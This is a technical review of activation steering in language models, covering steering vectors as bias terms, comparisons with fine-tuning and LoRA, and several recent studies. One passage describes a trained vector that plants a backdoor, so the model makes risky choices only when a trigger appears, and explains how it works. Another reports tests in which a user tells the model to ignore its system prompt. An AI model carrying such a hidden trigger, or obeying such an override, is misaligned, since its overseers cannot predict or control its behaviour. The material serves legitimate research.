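Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) argue in *MetaSteer* that edits to the residual stream have limited specificity because they can affect many later computations at once. This is plausible, since every later layer receives the vector, including layers unrelated to the intended behaviour. But they assert this in a sentence of their literature review and do not test it.

The argument also applies to head and MLP outputs, because whatever we add to them joins the stream in the same block. Jafari and colleagues give this as a reason for steering the attention projections, since the effects then spread through residual connections and later blocks.

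A head is narrower because it can write in few directions. A vector strongly affects a later component only if it overlaps with what that component reads, and Merullo and colleagues found that some heads communicate through only one or two dimensions. A vector restricted to those dimensions could be very specific, wherever someone adds it. To limit which layers receive a vector at all, we have to add it to the input of a single component, as in pre-MLP steering, or as Sinii and colleagues did when they inserted a vector into the values of one head.

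MetaSteer trains low-rank changes to the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Because it changes queries and keys, it can alter which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the change depends on the input. On AxBench, which tests steering towards given concepts, it scored 1.55 out of 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting, the best method previously reported on that test. This result is little evidence about where to add a vector, because MetaSteer adds none and Jafari and colleagues did not train the same method on the residual stream.

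Across 150 concepts, the average shift that MetaSteer produced had a higher cosine similarity to the vector from Contrastive Activation Addition for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, than for changes like how a text develops its argument. A fixed vector may be enough when every token needs roughly the same push, while other behaviours may need an edit that varies with context. This comparison used only one particular fixed vector, though, and another might fit better.

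Attention outputs may also tolerate stronger edits than MLP outputs. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method for making a model's outputs more varied and tests it on a small Gemma model writing software tests. Editing the MLP output worked well at moderate strengths, but the attention result could be edited more strongly, before the output matrix, without ruining the text. One suggested reason is that later layers can adapt to the change. However, except for the MLP in the same block, those layers also come after an edit to the MLP output. The output matrix also rescales edits made before it, so the same nominal strength can change the stream by very different amounts.

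### Do the results conflict?

Adila and colleagues found that post-block edits can nearly match fine-tuning, while Genadi and colleagues found that steering the residual stream hardly reduced sycophancy. These results are compatible because training an adapter and training a probe are different problems. An adapter is adjusted by its effect on the output, so training can find useful directions among everything the stream contains, and the extra information helps. But when a probe is trained only to classify activations, that information gives it more ways to classify well using a direction that the model doesn't use.

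The tasks differ too. When training a model for mathematics or question answering, the goal is a large improvement on that task, and Adila and colleagues say they did not comprehensively study side effects. Specificity matters more to someone who wants a chat model to stop giving in to users, because they need a small change that leaves the model's other behavior alone.

For constant vectors computed from examples, the evidence favours looking for the vector in selected heads, at least when the behaviour depends on recognisable words. Tallini and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation of their own method. The evidence does not favour adding the vector at the heads. Someone who has found vectors for several heads in a layer can still combine them and add the result to the residual stream with a single hook.

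## In what sense is a steering vector a bias term?

Adding a constant vector to the residual stream after a block has exactly the same effect as adding it to the bias of the block's last linear layer. When Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, they described steering vectors as acting like "virtual bias terms". The equivalence holds at any steering strength, but only under conditions that several popular steering methods, including Activation Addition, don't meet.

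### The identity

An MLP finishes by multiplying its neurons' activations a by an output matrix W and adding a bias b. The block adds the result to y, the stream as it stands after attention:

x′ = y + Wa + b

If we then steer with a vector v at strength m, the stream becomes

y + Wa + b + mv = y + Wa + (b + mv)

An unsteered block with a bias of b + mv would produce the same result as the steered block. Every later layer then receives the same numbers, so the model's predictions are the same, apart from rounding errors.

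In the width-two model, y is (1.5, 0.5), the neuron outputs 1, W is (−0.5, 1) and there is no bias, so the block's result is (1, 1.5). Steering with v = (0, 1) at strength 2 changes the result to (1, 3.5), and so does giving the MLP a bias of (0, 2). At a token where the neuron outputs 0, both methods still add (0, 2).

The same argument works for attention because it doesn't depend on how the model computed y or a. A vector added between attention and the MLP is equivalent to a bias on the attention output. For example, *Inference-Time Intervention* adds ασθ to the result of each chosen head, where θ is a direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. All three are constants, so the shifts in one layer add up to a constant vector in the stream, which acts as a bias on that layer's attention output.

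Llama models have no biases in their MLPs, so we have to add one. This is the same as changing b from 0 to mv, which adds d numbers to the model and leaves W unchanged.

A constant steering vector is one possible value of the bias, so no method of choosing the vector can do better than the best possible bias at the same place.

The blog post *implementing activation steering* mentions two practical advantages of changing a bias. No extra code has to run once the bias is in place, and the user could in principle export the steered model. However, the new bias applies to everyone who uses that copy of the model, while a hook can add a different vector for each request.

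The post uses the bias of the layer after the vector, rather than the one before it. If a layer computes Wh + b and we add v to its input, we get

W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)

so the new bias is b + Wv. The post warns that this generally doesn't work for the residual stream. One reason is that the next layer reads the stream through a normalisation. Another is that the skip path carries v to all the later layers, so changing one layer's bias would leave the others without it. Using the bias of the layer before the injection point avoids both problems. The post's method does work for pre-MLP steering, where we add v to the normalised copy that only the MLP reads.

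### What breaks the identity

A steering vector acts as a bias term only if it adds the same values at every token position. Activation Addition adds different values at different positions. In the "I love dogs" example, it added 0 and 21 at the first two positions and nothing at the other two. Vectors tied to particular positions are more like GPT-2's position embeddings, which the model adds before its first layer to mark where each token is.

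Panickssery and colleagues add one vector at every position after the prompt. We can reproduce this with a bias if we switch it on after the model has processed the prompt, because the key-value cache keeps the prompt's unsteered keys and values. If the bias is on from the start, it also steers the prompt, and the result is generally different.

The strength also has to be constant. Conditional steering adds a vector only when the input meets some condition, for example when a classifier detects a harmful request. The equivalent bias is b + mv for inputs that meet the condition and b for the rest, so no single bias works for both. Recalculating the strength from the length of each token's stream vector causes the same problem, but setting it once from an average over many tokens does not.

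Removing a direction breaks the identity because the amount removed depends on the input. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use a one-sided version to suppress a concept. With w as the concept's vector, they replace the stream h by

h − max(0, h·w) w/‖w‖²

When the method suppresses a concept whose vector w is (0, 2), a stream of (1, 1.5) becomes (1, 0), but a stream of (1, −1) doesn't change because it already points away from w. To promote the concept, the method adds a multiple of w. It is therefore a bias shift only when it promotes a concept.

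Changing both W and b isn't enough to reproduce the removal of a direction from the residual stream. It can remove the direction from the MLP's output, but not from y, which arrives by the skip path and doesn't pass through W.

Some models also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes an RMSNorm on both the input and the output of every attention and MLP layer. The original version, described in *Gemma* (2024), normalised only the inputs, so the identity holds there. In Gemma 2, a block's last step is

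x′ = y + N(Wa + b)

Steering after the block adds mv outside N, while changing the bias adds it inside.

Suppose Wa + b is (3, 4), which N turns into (0.85, 1.13), as in the earlier normalisation example. Adding (1, 0) after N gives (1.85, 1.13), but adding it to the bias gives (1, 1). The difference grows with steering strength. Adding (100, 0) after N gives (100.85, 1.13), but adding it to the bias gives about (1.41, 0.05).

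We can restore the identity by adding the bias after the normalisation, so that x′ = y + N(Wa + b) + mv. RMSNorm has no such bias, although layer normalisation usually does.

### One formula for fine-tuning, LoRA and steering

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use the bias description to put three ways of changing a model into one formula. They write a layer's output as

(W + m₁ΔW)a + (b + m₂Δb)

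where ΔW and Δb are the changes and m₁ and m₂ are their strengths. Fine-tuning a single layer, which they call local weight fine-tuning, changes both W and b. LoRA changes only W, by a low-rank matrix BA. Steering changes only b.

The table compares what each method adds to the output and how many numbers it must store. The last column is for one MLP output matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, which maps 14,336 neurons to a stream of width 4,096.

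| Method | Added to the output | Numbers to store | In Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | m(ΔWa + Δb) | d_in × d_out + d_out | about 58.7 million |
| LoRA, rank r | mBAa | r × (d_in + d_out) | 73,728 at rank 4 |
| Steering vector | mv | d_out | 4,096 |

The steering vector is 18 times smaller than the rank-4 LoRA. Even a rank-1 LoRA would need 18,432 numbers, because it stores both which combination of neurons to read and which direction to write.

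The main difference in what the two methods can do is that a steering vector adds the same amount each time, while LoRA's addition depends on the neurons' activations. Suppose an MLP has one neuron and LoRA adds 0.5 times its activation to some direction in the stream. The addition is 0.5 when the neuron outputs 1, 1.5 when it outputs 3 and nothing when it outputs 0. LoRA could imitate a steering vector only if some combination of neurons always had the same activation.

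Xu and colleagues also give weight changes an adjustable strength, as people already do with steering vectors. People normally use fine-tuned weights at a strength of one, but here we can double, halve or reverse the change. We can then compare how the methods behave as the strength varies.

The shared formula describes their experiments only loosely, because they added steering vectors to the residual stream but trained the weight changes in the MLP output matrix. In Gemma 2, one of their two models, only the weight changes pass through the output normalisation, so the steering vectors are not a shift of the same layer's bias.

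### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at layer 20 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at layer 14. They used three datasets: a test of psychopathic personality tendencies, questions that invite power-seeking answers, and ten concepts from AxBench. They trained each kind of change with two objectives, ordinary fine-tuning on example responses and RePS, which Wu and colleagues designed to make a concept more likely under positive steering and less likely under negative steering. They also tested difference-of-means vectors, which need no training.

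Each question q comes with two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. For a restaurant review, these might be a sentence of praise and a complaint. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, the two measures are

preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference describes which of the two answers the model favours. Utility is supposed to describe whether the model can still do the task, whichever answer it favours.

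Suppose an unsteered model gives the praise a probability of 0.03 and the complaint 0.01. With natural logarithms, preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and utility is log(0.04/0.96), or about −3.2. Strong steering might change the probabilities to 0.006 and 0.0002. Preference rises to 3.4 because the praise is now 30 times as likely as the complaint. Utility falls to −5.1 because both answers are less likely than before.

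Any two probabilities can be split into a total and a ratio, so the formula works without the assumption Xu and colleagues use to justify it, which is that preference and utility are independent. The total is a doubtful measure of competence because it doesn't count an excellent review written in different words. When the two answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token instead, so the numbers in the formula are no longer probabilities of whole answers.

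For all three kinds of change, the preference curve usually had three regions. At small positive or negative strengths, preference changed roughly in proportion to m. The trend then changed in a transitional region, and the curve flattened at large strengths. Utility was usually highest near m = 0, fell as the strength increased in either direction, and eventually levelled off. Sometimes a small amount of steering raised utility slightly.

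The fall in utility agrees with what Panickssery and colleagues saw in generated text. They limited the range of multipliers they used because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at larger ones. The curves for vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning are similar, which suggests that the trade-off isn't specific to steering and also appears when a weight change is scaled up far enough.

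Two vectors can both be bias shifts and still differ a lot in how well they steer. On the personality test, the Gemma model was 50 percent accurate without steering, 53 percent with the difference-of-means vector, and 99 percent with the best trained vector.

### Do activations leave a manifold?

Xu and colleagues explain the curves with what they call the activation manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface within a larger space. The hypothesis is that training leaves a model's activations on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the stream has coordinates, and that the later layers work reliably only near it. A small steering vector moves an activation towards the desired concept while keeping it close to the surface, but a large one moves it into a region where the later layers work less reliably.

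They express this with a "validity" factor D(m), which is close to one near the surface and falls towards zero far from it. For positive strengths,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

where m₊ is the strength at which steering meets the surface, L is the scale over which validity falls, and p determines how steeply it falls. Negative strengths have their own three values. The two curves are then

preference = (αm + β) D(m) + c

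utility = β′ D(m) + c′

where α is how well the steering vector lines up with the concept's direction, and the other letters are constants. While D is close to one, preference is a straight line with slope α. Utility has no αm term because they assume that the steering vector is perpendicular to the direction for utility, so utility changes only through D.

These formulas fitted the measured curves with an R² above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the data's average. But this is weak evidence for a manifold, because the researchers inferred D from the curves it was supposed to explain and never measured how far any activation was from a manifold.

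The preference formula also has nine adjustable numbers. As the strength grows, it can describe a curve that keeps rising (p below one half), levels off (p equal to one half) or falls back towards c (p above one half). A formula this flexible should fit most smooth curves of roughly the right shape. Under the hypothesis, one property of the activations affects both measures, so requiring the same D in both formulas would be a stricter test, but Xu and colleagues write a separate D for each.

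For steering vectors on AxBench, preference curves fitted to the training data predicted the test data with an R² between 0.65 and 0.80. For local fine-tuning on the same data, R² was negative in all four cases and as low as −12, which is much worse than guessing the average. For LoRA, it was negative in three of four cases. The test sets had only eight examples per concept, so some of this could be noise. Still, if distance from a manifold explained all three methods equally well, we would expect their R² values to be closer.

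Normalisation is a simpler explanation for at least part of the shape, since we would expect it to produce flat ends even if there were no manifold. A very large vector almost entirely determines the normalised copy of the stream. Later layers can do little to change that, because their normalised inputs limit the size of their outputs. The logits therefore approach fixed values, whatever the prompt was, so preference and utility both level off. A similar argument applies to scaled-up weight changes, although there the final values can depend on the prompt. Normalisation doesn't explain why utility falls at moderate strengths, and the experiments may not have used strengths high enough for the limit to matter.

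Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the manifold is an assumption that may not hold for very large or diverse models. The bias identity doesn't depend on this assumption, because it follows from algebra. We could test the hypothesis more directly by measuring how far steered activations are from normal ones, and checking whether vectors of the same length do more damage when they move activations further from normal.

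The hypothesis also led to a new training method, SPLIT. It minimises the losses on both answers, to protect utility, and adds a penalty whenever preference is below a chosen margin. On AxBench, a judge model rated responses for the concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, out of 2. With steering vectors in Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 and RePS 1.56. With LoRA in Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.64 and RePS 1.65. The biggest gain was for LoRA in Qwen, from 1.40 to 1.64. SPLIT needs only the measures of preference and utility, so its results are not evidence for the manifold either.

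### Training only the biases

Steering can be seen as a change to one bias. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) tested how much a model can learn when we change all of them. It used BERT, an older family of transformers that read a whole text at once and that people usually fine-tune for classification, and froze everything except the biases and the final classification layer.

The table shows average scores for the smaller BERT model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

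| What they trained | Share of parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 82.3 |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 |
| Query and neuron-input biases | 0.04% | 81.1 |
| Neuron-input biases | 0.03% | 80.0 |
| Query biases | 0.01% | 76.6 |
| Randomly chosen parameters | 0.09% | 78.5 |
| Nothing in BERT | 0% | 62.1 |

Training only the biases, as BitFit does, worked better than training the same number of randomly chosen parameters, even when those came in complete rows or columns. The small number of trained parameters therefore doesn't fully explain the result. On GLUE's official test set, the larger BERT model scored 80.9 with BitFit, while earlier papers had reported 81.5 and 81.8 for full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, BitFit did better than full fine-tuning with small training sets and worse with large ones.

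Ben-Zaken and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly exposes abilities the model already has. This would also help explain why steering works. But their results are only indirect evidence for that explanation, because their method, BitFit, changes biases in every layer, while most steering methods add one vector in one place.

The biases that changed most were those of the queries and of the neurons' inputs. These don't match a steering vector, because they act inside a layer and affect the stream only after further computation. The neuron-input biases are also more flexible than pre-MLP steering. The smaller BERT has a width of 768 and 3,072 neurons per MLP, so a vector added to the MLP's input can shift the neurons in only 768 independent ways, while the biases can shift each neuron separately.

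The key biases didn't change at all, which fits the earlier attention algebra, where a vector added to every key cancels out.

BERT is a post-norm model, so it normalises the stream itself after each addition. A vector added after one of its blocks therefore matches the bias of the block's final layer normalisation. The MLP's output bias acts before that normalisation, so it has a different effect, much as in Gemma 2.

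### Do biases and steering vectors train differently?

People can train a steering vector the same way they train a bias, but Wu and colleagues argue that training affects the two differently. They compare a steering vector with a version of BitFit that trains a single bias, such as the one on an attention or MLP output matrix. The bias usually acts before the layer's output joins the stream, and the steering vector acts afterwards. This difference in position can't matter by itself, because the order of additions doesn't change a sum, but they also give a proof of their claim.

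Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which describes how quickly the loss changes as the parameter changes. Let g be the gradient for the residual stream after a layer. If we add αv to the stream there, the gradient for v is αg. For the bias, Wu and colleagues consider a layer of the form

h′ = h + f(Wh + b)

where f is whatever the layer does after adding b. The bias can affect h′ only through f, so its gradient is Jᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of f and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. (Their printed result has an extra factor of Wᵀ, which doesn't follow from the steps they give. Their point doesn't depend on it.)

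Suppose f sets negative numbers to zero, Wh + b is (2, −1) and g is (0.3, 0.4). The second coordinate of Wh + b is negative, so a small change to its bias doesn't change the output of f, and the gradient for b is (0.3, 0). The gradient for a steering vector with α = 1 is g itself, (0.3, 0.4).

Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias can move only in certain directions, so the two kinds of training explore different subspaces. The gradients do differ, but this doesn't always restrict the bias to those directions. Another token might activate the second coordinate and provide the missing part of the gradient. If J is invertible, no direction is missing.

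The proof applies to a bias inside f, such as one on the neurons' inputs. For a bias on the MLP's final output, f leaves its input unchanged, so J is the identity matrix and the gradient is g. A steering vector added after the block has gradient αg, which differs only by the constant factor α. If α = 1 and both start from zero and act at the same positions, they have the same values at every training step. Under these conditions, a steering vector in models like Llama is equivalent to an MLP output bias, which is one of the examples that Wu and colleagues name.

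The other example, a bias on the attention output, is added before the MLP in the same block, so the gradient with respect to the bias includes the MLP's response. The bias therefore matches a steering vector added between attention and the MLP, but not one added after the block.

However, Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, where the proof does apply to output biases. In these models f is the output normalisation, whose Jacobian removes one direction and rescales the rest. Training a bias before that normalisation would generally give a different result from training a steering vector after the block.

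## How much can added vectors do compared with training the weights?

Adding a steering vector often works almost as well as training the weights, even though the vector contains a few thousand numbers and a large model has billions of weights. Constant vectors can come within a few points of full fine-tuning on tasks that the model can already partly do, but they tend to fall further behind when the model has to learn something new.

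### One trained vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and trained one steering vector for each layer. They added each vector to the residual stream at the end of its block. In Llama 3.1 8B, this means training 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is less than 0.002 percent of the number of weights in the model.

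Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if it gives the correct answer inside a \boxed{} command and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the vectors to make the rewarded solutions more likely. For comparison, they also trained the same models with full fine-tuning and with a rank-4 LoRA.

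The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on other problems from the same set. The results are from the first version of the paper.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63% | 78.91% | 73.84% | 76.49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26% | 86.49% | 79.89% | 85.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08% | 76.49% | 70.36% | 74.24% |
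| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.03% | 87.22% | 87.22% | 85.41% |

The vectors matched full fine-tuning in the instruction-tuned Llama model and scored 5 to 7 points lower in the others. Sinii and colleagues also used a harder set, MATH. They trained each model on one set at a time and tested it on both. Of the 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors scored higher than full fine-tuning in five, the same in one and lower in ten, by at most 6.9 points.

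These tests may understate how well full fine-tuning can perform. When Sinii and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, full fine-tuning reached 44.5 percent, the vectors 51.4 percent and LoRA 53.7 percent. They think that changing fewer numbers protected the model from overfitting. But they acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so better settings might have helped full fine-tuning.

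LoRA beat the vectors in 13 of the 16 combinations, by up to 7.3 points. Sinii and colleagues conclude that some tasks need a more targeted change than a constant vector can make. This is plausible, but LoRA also had many more trainable parameters, so its advantage could come from its size as well as from its ability to adjust the change to the input.

### Were the skills already there?

Sinii and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the model already has rather than creating new ones. They assume that a vector can only amplify existing features, so if vectors do almost as well as full fine-tuning, the existing features must be almost enough.

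They call this a working assumption, and it isn't true in general. Suppose a neuron outputs p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, where p and q are each 1 if a particular feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The neuron is active only when both features are present. A steering vector that raises its input by 1 changes the output to p + q, so the neuron is now active when either feature is present. With the same weights, it computes "or" instead of "and", which the original model may not have computed anywhere. Still, 131,072 numbers can't store much mathematical knowledge, so most of what the steered model uses was probably in the weights already.

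The scores before training are harder to interpret. A correct answer without a box counts as wrong, so the 0.63 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B may partly reflect the format of its answers. If so, the model already had the skills, and much of the improvement came from learning to box its answers. Vectors trained on MATH raised this model's GSM8K score to 69.6 percent, nearly as high as vectors trained on GSM8K itself. We would expect this if the vectors mostly taught the answer format, but also if they taught general reasoning habits. Counting the untrained model's correct answers, boxed or not, would help to separate the two explanations.

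The instruction-tuned Llama model is a better test because it already scored 66 percent, so it must have used the box often. Its 21-point gain is therefore less likely to come mostly from formatting.

Part of the improvement may also come from making the model's choices less random, which is useful but isn't a new reasoning skill. In their follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for single layers. No single-layer vector did as well as vectors trained for all layers together when the model sampled each token from the predicted probabilities, but several did when it always chose the most probable token. They suggest that a single vector can find the right mechanism but can't make the model confident enough in the resulting choices.

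The follow-up gives better evidence that the vectors use features from the original model. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for all layers of a base model and inserted them into its instruction-tuned version. In two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B, the transferred vectors produced 55 to 94 percent of the gain from vectors trained for the instruction-tuned model. They probably would not have worked so well if instruction tuning had replaced the features they act on.

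Transfer the other way was weaker, at 28 to 38 percent. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B even made the instruction-tuned version worse. So related models share many useful directions, but a vector that helps one may not help another.

### Steering towards concepts

People also use steering to change the subject or style of a response. AxBench tests this with concepts such as "terms related to apple trees". Its scores are out of 2 and combine ratings for the concept, instruction-following and fluency.

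Wu and colleagues used AxBench to compare prompting with vectors, LoRA and LoReFT. They trained the vectors, LoRA and LoReFT with RePS, using 72 pairs of responses per concept, and tried many training settings for each method. LoRA and LoReFT had rank 4 and acted at four layers, while each vector acted at one. The table shows scores for Gemma 3 and two smaller Gemma 2 models. Each Gemma 2 model was tested on two sets of concepts, and the table uses the set on which vectors did better. The difference-of-means scores come from the original AxBench tests.

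| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Trained vector | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.32 | not tested | not tested |

All three trained methods beat prompting in the smallest model, but prompting beat them in the larger ones. Larger models follow written instructions better, so prompting is harder for steering to beat. The table also shows that scores depend heavily on how researchers obtain the vector. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a trained vector scored almost three times as high as a difference of means, though both add a constant vector to the stream.

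The constant vectors beat LoRA and LoReFT in the three larger models, which is more surprising because both methods can adapt to the input. Wu and colleagues say that a more thorough search for training settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT also edited only the prompt, so its effect had to last through the whole response. The Gemma 3 models could write up to 768 tokens, compared with 128 for the smaller models, which may be one reason LoReFT did so badly with those models.

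Other results on the same benchmark suggest that the ranking depends heavily on training. When Xu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with RePS, LoRA did slightly better than the vectors. MetaSteer, which, like LoRA, depends on the input, beat prompting in a Llama model. So AxBench shows that a constant vector is competitive for adding a concept to a response, especially with little training data. It doesn't show that flexible methods are worse in principle.

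Vectors had a clearer advantage when a user tried to override a restriction. Wu and colleagues tried to enforce 20 rules about what a response may contain, using either a system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) or a vector. The user then told the model to ignore its system prompt. This could weaken the prompt's instructions, but the vector stays in place whatever the user writes. In the largest model, the vector scored 0.73, compared with 0.28 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. When the user made no such attempt, prompting was better than vectors at suppressing concepts.

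### Does fine-tuning itself add a constant vector?

If constant vectors can nearly replace fine-tuning, fine-tuning may mostly add a constant vector to the model's activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in Gemma 3 12B. A model reasons out of context when it applies what it learned in fine-tuning to questions quite unlike its training examples.

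One task trained the model always to choose the riskier of two options, without labelling which was riskier, and then tested whether it described itself as willing to take risks. Another trained it on distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then asked which city it was. A third trained it on inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, that had been given a meaningless name, and tested whether it could describe the function.

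Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA on the MLP output matrix of a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The LoRA was therefore adding multiples of essentially one direction, although its rank of 64 allowed up to 64 independent directions.

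A LoRA can pass this test without adding a constant vector, because cosine similarity ignores length and Wang and colleagues treated opposite directions as alike. For example, it could add (0, 3) at one token and (0, −1) at another. To address this, they extracted a single vector of fixed length from the LoRA and steered with it. On the function task, the vector produced out-of-context reasoning in early layers, though less reliably than the LoRA did.

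Wang and colleagues trained vectors from scratch that did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. They added the vectors only at the last token before the answer in the risk task, and only at the made-up name of the city or function in the other two. These vectors are constant in value but would not work as an ordinary bias term, which acts at every position.

Adding the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345" also worked well in early layers to make "City 12345" mean London. But the trained vectors had very little similarity to such differences, and vectors from separate training runs had little similarity to one another. So a constant vector that reproduces the effect of fine-tuning isn't necessarily the change that fine-tuning made.

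### How a constant can have a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues also trained a vector to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. The model was supposed to make risky choices when the prompt contained the trigger and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector to the last token every time, yet the model chose correctly on almost all new prompts of the kind used in training.

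They suggest that the vector changes the last token's query, which determines how much weight an attention head gives each token. Suppose a head gives equal weight to ten tokens, one of which is the trigger. If the change to the query raises the trigger's score by 4 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the trigger's weight rises from 10 percent to about 86 percent. The last token then receives mostly the trigger's value, which could push the model towards risk. When there is no trigger, no score changes and the head behaves as before.

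To test this, Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original queries in every layer, and the backdoor stopped working. They describe the evidence as preliminary. The model also failed the out-of-context part of this task, which was to report that it had a backdoor. With either LoRA or the vector, it did worse on that part than the original model.

The backdoor shows that applying the same edit to every input can affect some inputs differently from others if the later layers already distinguish those inputs. So conditional behaviour alone doesn't show that fine-tuning made a conditional change.

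### Adding the average change from fine-tuning

A more direct test is to measure the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, then add that difference to the original model's activations. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which studies why models follow misleading hints. They asked multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and called it caving when the model chose that option.

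They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3, a chat model that other researchers made by fine-tuning it on 939,000 examples. At layer 12 or 14, they computed the difference between the two models' average residual streams at the last prompt token, using prompts without cues. They then added this difference to the base model at the same place and tested the effect on 120 prompts not used to compute the difference.

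| What Gupta and colleagues added to the base model | Caving, layer 12 | Caving, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average change from fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Average change from eight chat turns in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The fine-tuned model caved on 78 percent of the prompts, so a single vector was enough to reproduce this effect of fine-tuning. Caving includes every choice of the suggested option, even on questions that the model couldn't answer correctly without the cue. The vector did not reproduce all of the fine-tuned model's ability, since the steered base model answered 40 percent of the questions correctly without cues, compared with 79 percent for the fine-tuned model. Of the 120 test prompts, 45 shared a question with a prompt used to compute the vector, although with a different cue.

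Gupta and colleagues also measured the average change from fine-tuning on general prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. This vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the successful one, but adding it raised caving only to 0.28. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so about half of the vector's squared length lies in other directions. The vector from the chat turns had about the same similarity, 0.64 to 0.72, but worked much better, so cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two vectors will have the same effect.

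This result also suggests that fine-tuning changed the activations differently, on average, for different kinds of prompts. If it had added the same vector on every prompt, the average change would have been the same for multiple-choice questions and general prompts, but only the average for multiple-choice questions produced much caving.

### Averaging or fitting

The average change may not be the best constant vector. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing vectors in transformers that make images or videos from text. These models start with random noise and remove it over many steps. The vectors differed between blocks and could differ between early and late steps, but were the same for every prompt.

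The researchers began with eight public models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding legible text or images that people prefer. For each model, they computed average vectors much as Gupta and colleagues did. They also trained a second set of vectors, without using the reward, to make the original model's output match the improved model's.

In the six image models, the average vectors recovered between 12 and 79 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, while the fitted vectors recovered 90 to 96 percent. For legible text, averaging recovered 21.5 percent and fitting recovered 94.4 percent. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted text vectors that pointed along the average ones, 96 percent of the fitted vectors' gain remained, so most of the gain came from directions that averaging had missed.

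Gupta and colleagues found that, for caving, the average change from fine-tuning reproduces its effect. There is much broader support for the separate claim that some constant vector reproduces the effect. Sinii and colleagues found this for mathematics, and Meral and colleagues for eight image and video models. When Meral's group trained vectors directly on the reward, they got 104.6 percent of the gain from the usual weight training for legible text and 103.6 percent for human preference.

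They also tested whether the vectors helped only on prompts that the original image model could already handle. They used 146 prompts that asked for particular objects and arrangements, each of which the original model had failed three times. On a fourth attempt it succeeded 14.9 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this by 64 percentage points, and the fitted vectors recovered 97.7 percent of the increase. A constant vector can therefore make a rare success common, but the original model must already have had much of the necessary ability, since it sometimes succeeded without the vector.

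### When does the change have to depend on the input?

Meral and colleagues compared the vectors with LoRA more fairly by giving both the same number of parameters and fitting them to the same improved models. They found no clear difference in seven of the eight models, and the vectors did better in the eighth, a video model. LoRA's ability to respond to the input gave it no visible advantage on these tasks.

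LoRA had an advantage when the task was to learn a new subject. Meral and colleagues used models fine-tuned with DreamBooth, which teaches an image model to draw a particular person or object from example pictures. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the improvement in likeness. For four other subjects, they recovered 73 to 95 percent, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. The vectors still did fairly well, perhaps because a new face is largely a combination of features the model can already draw.

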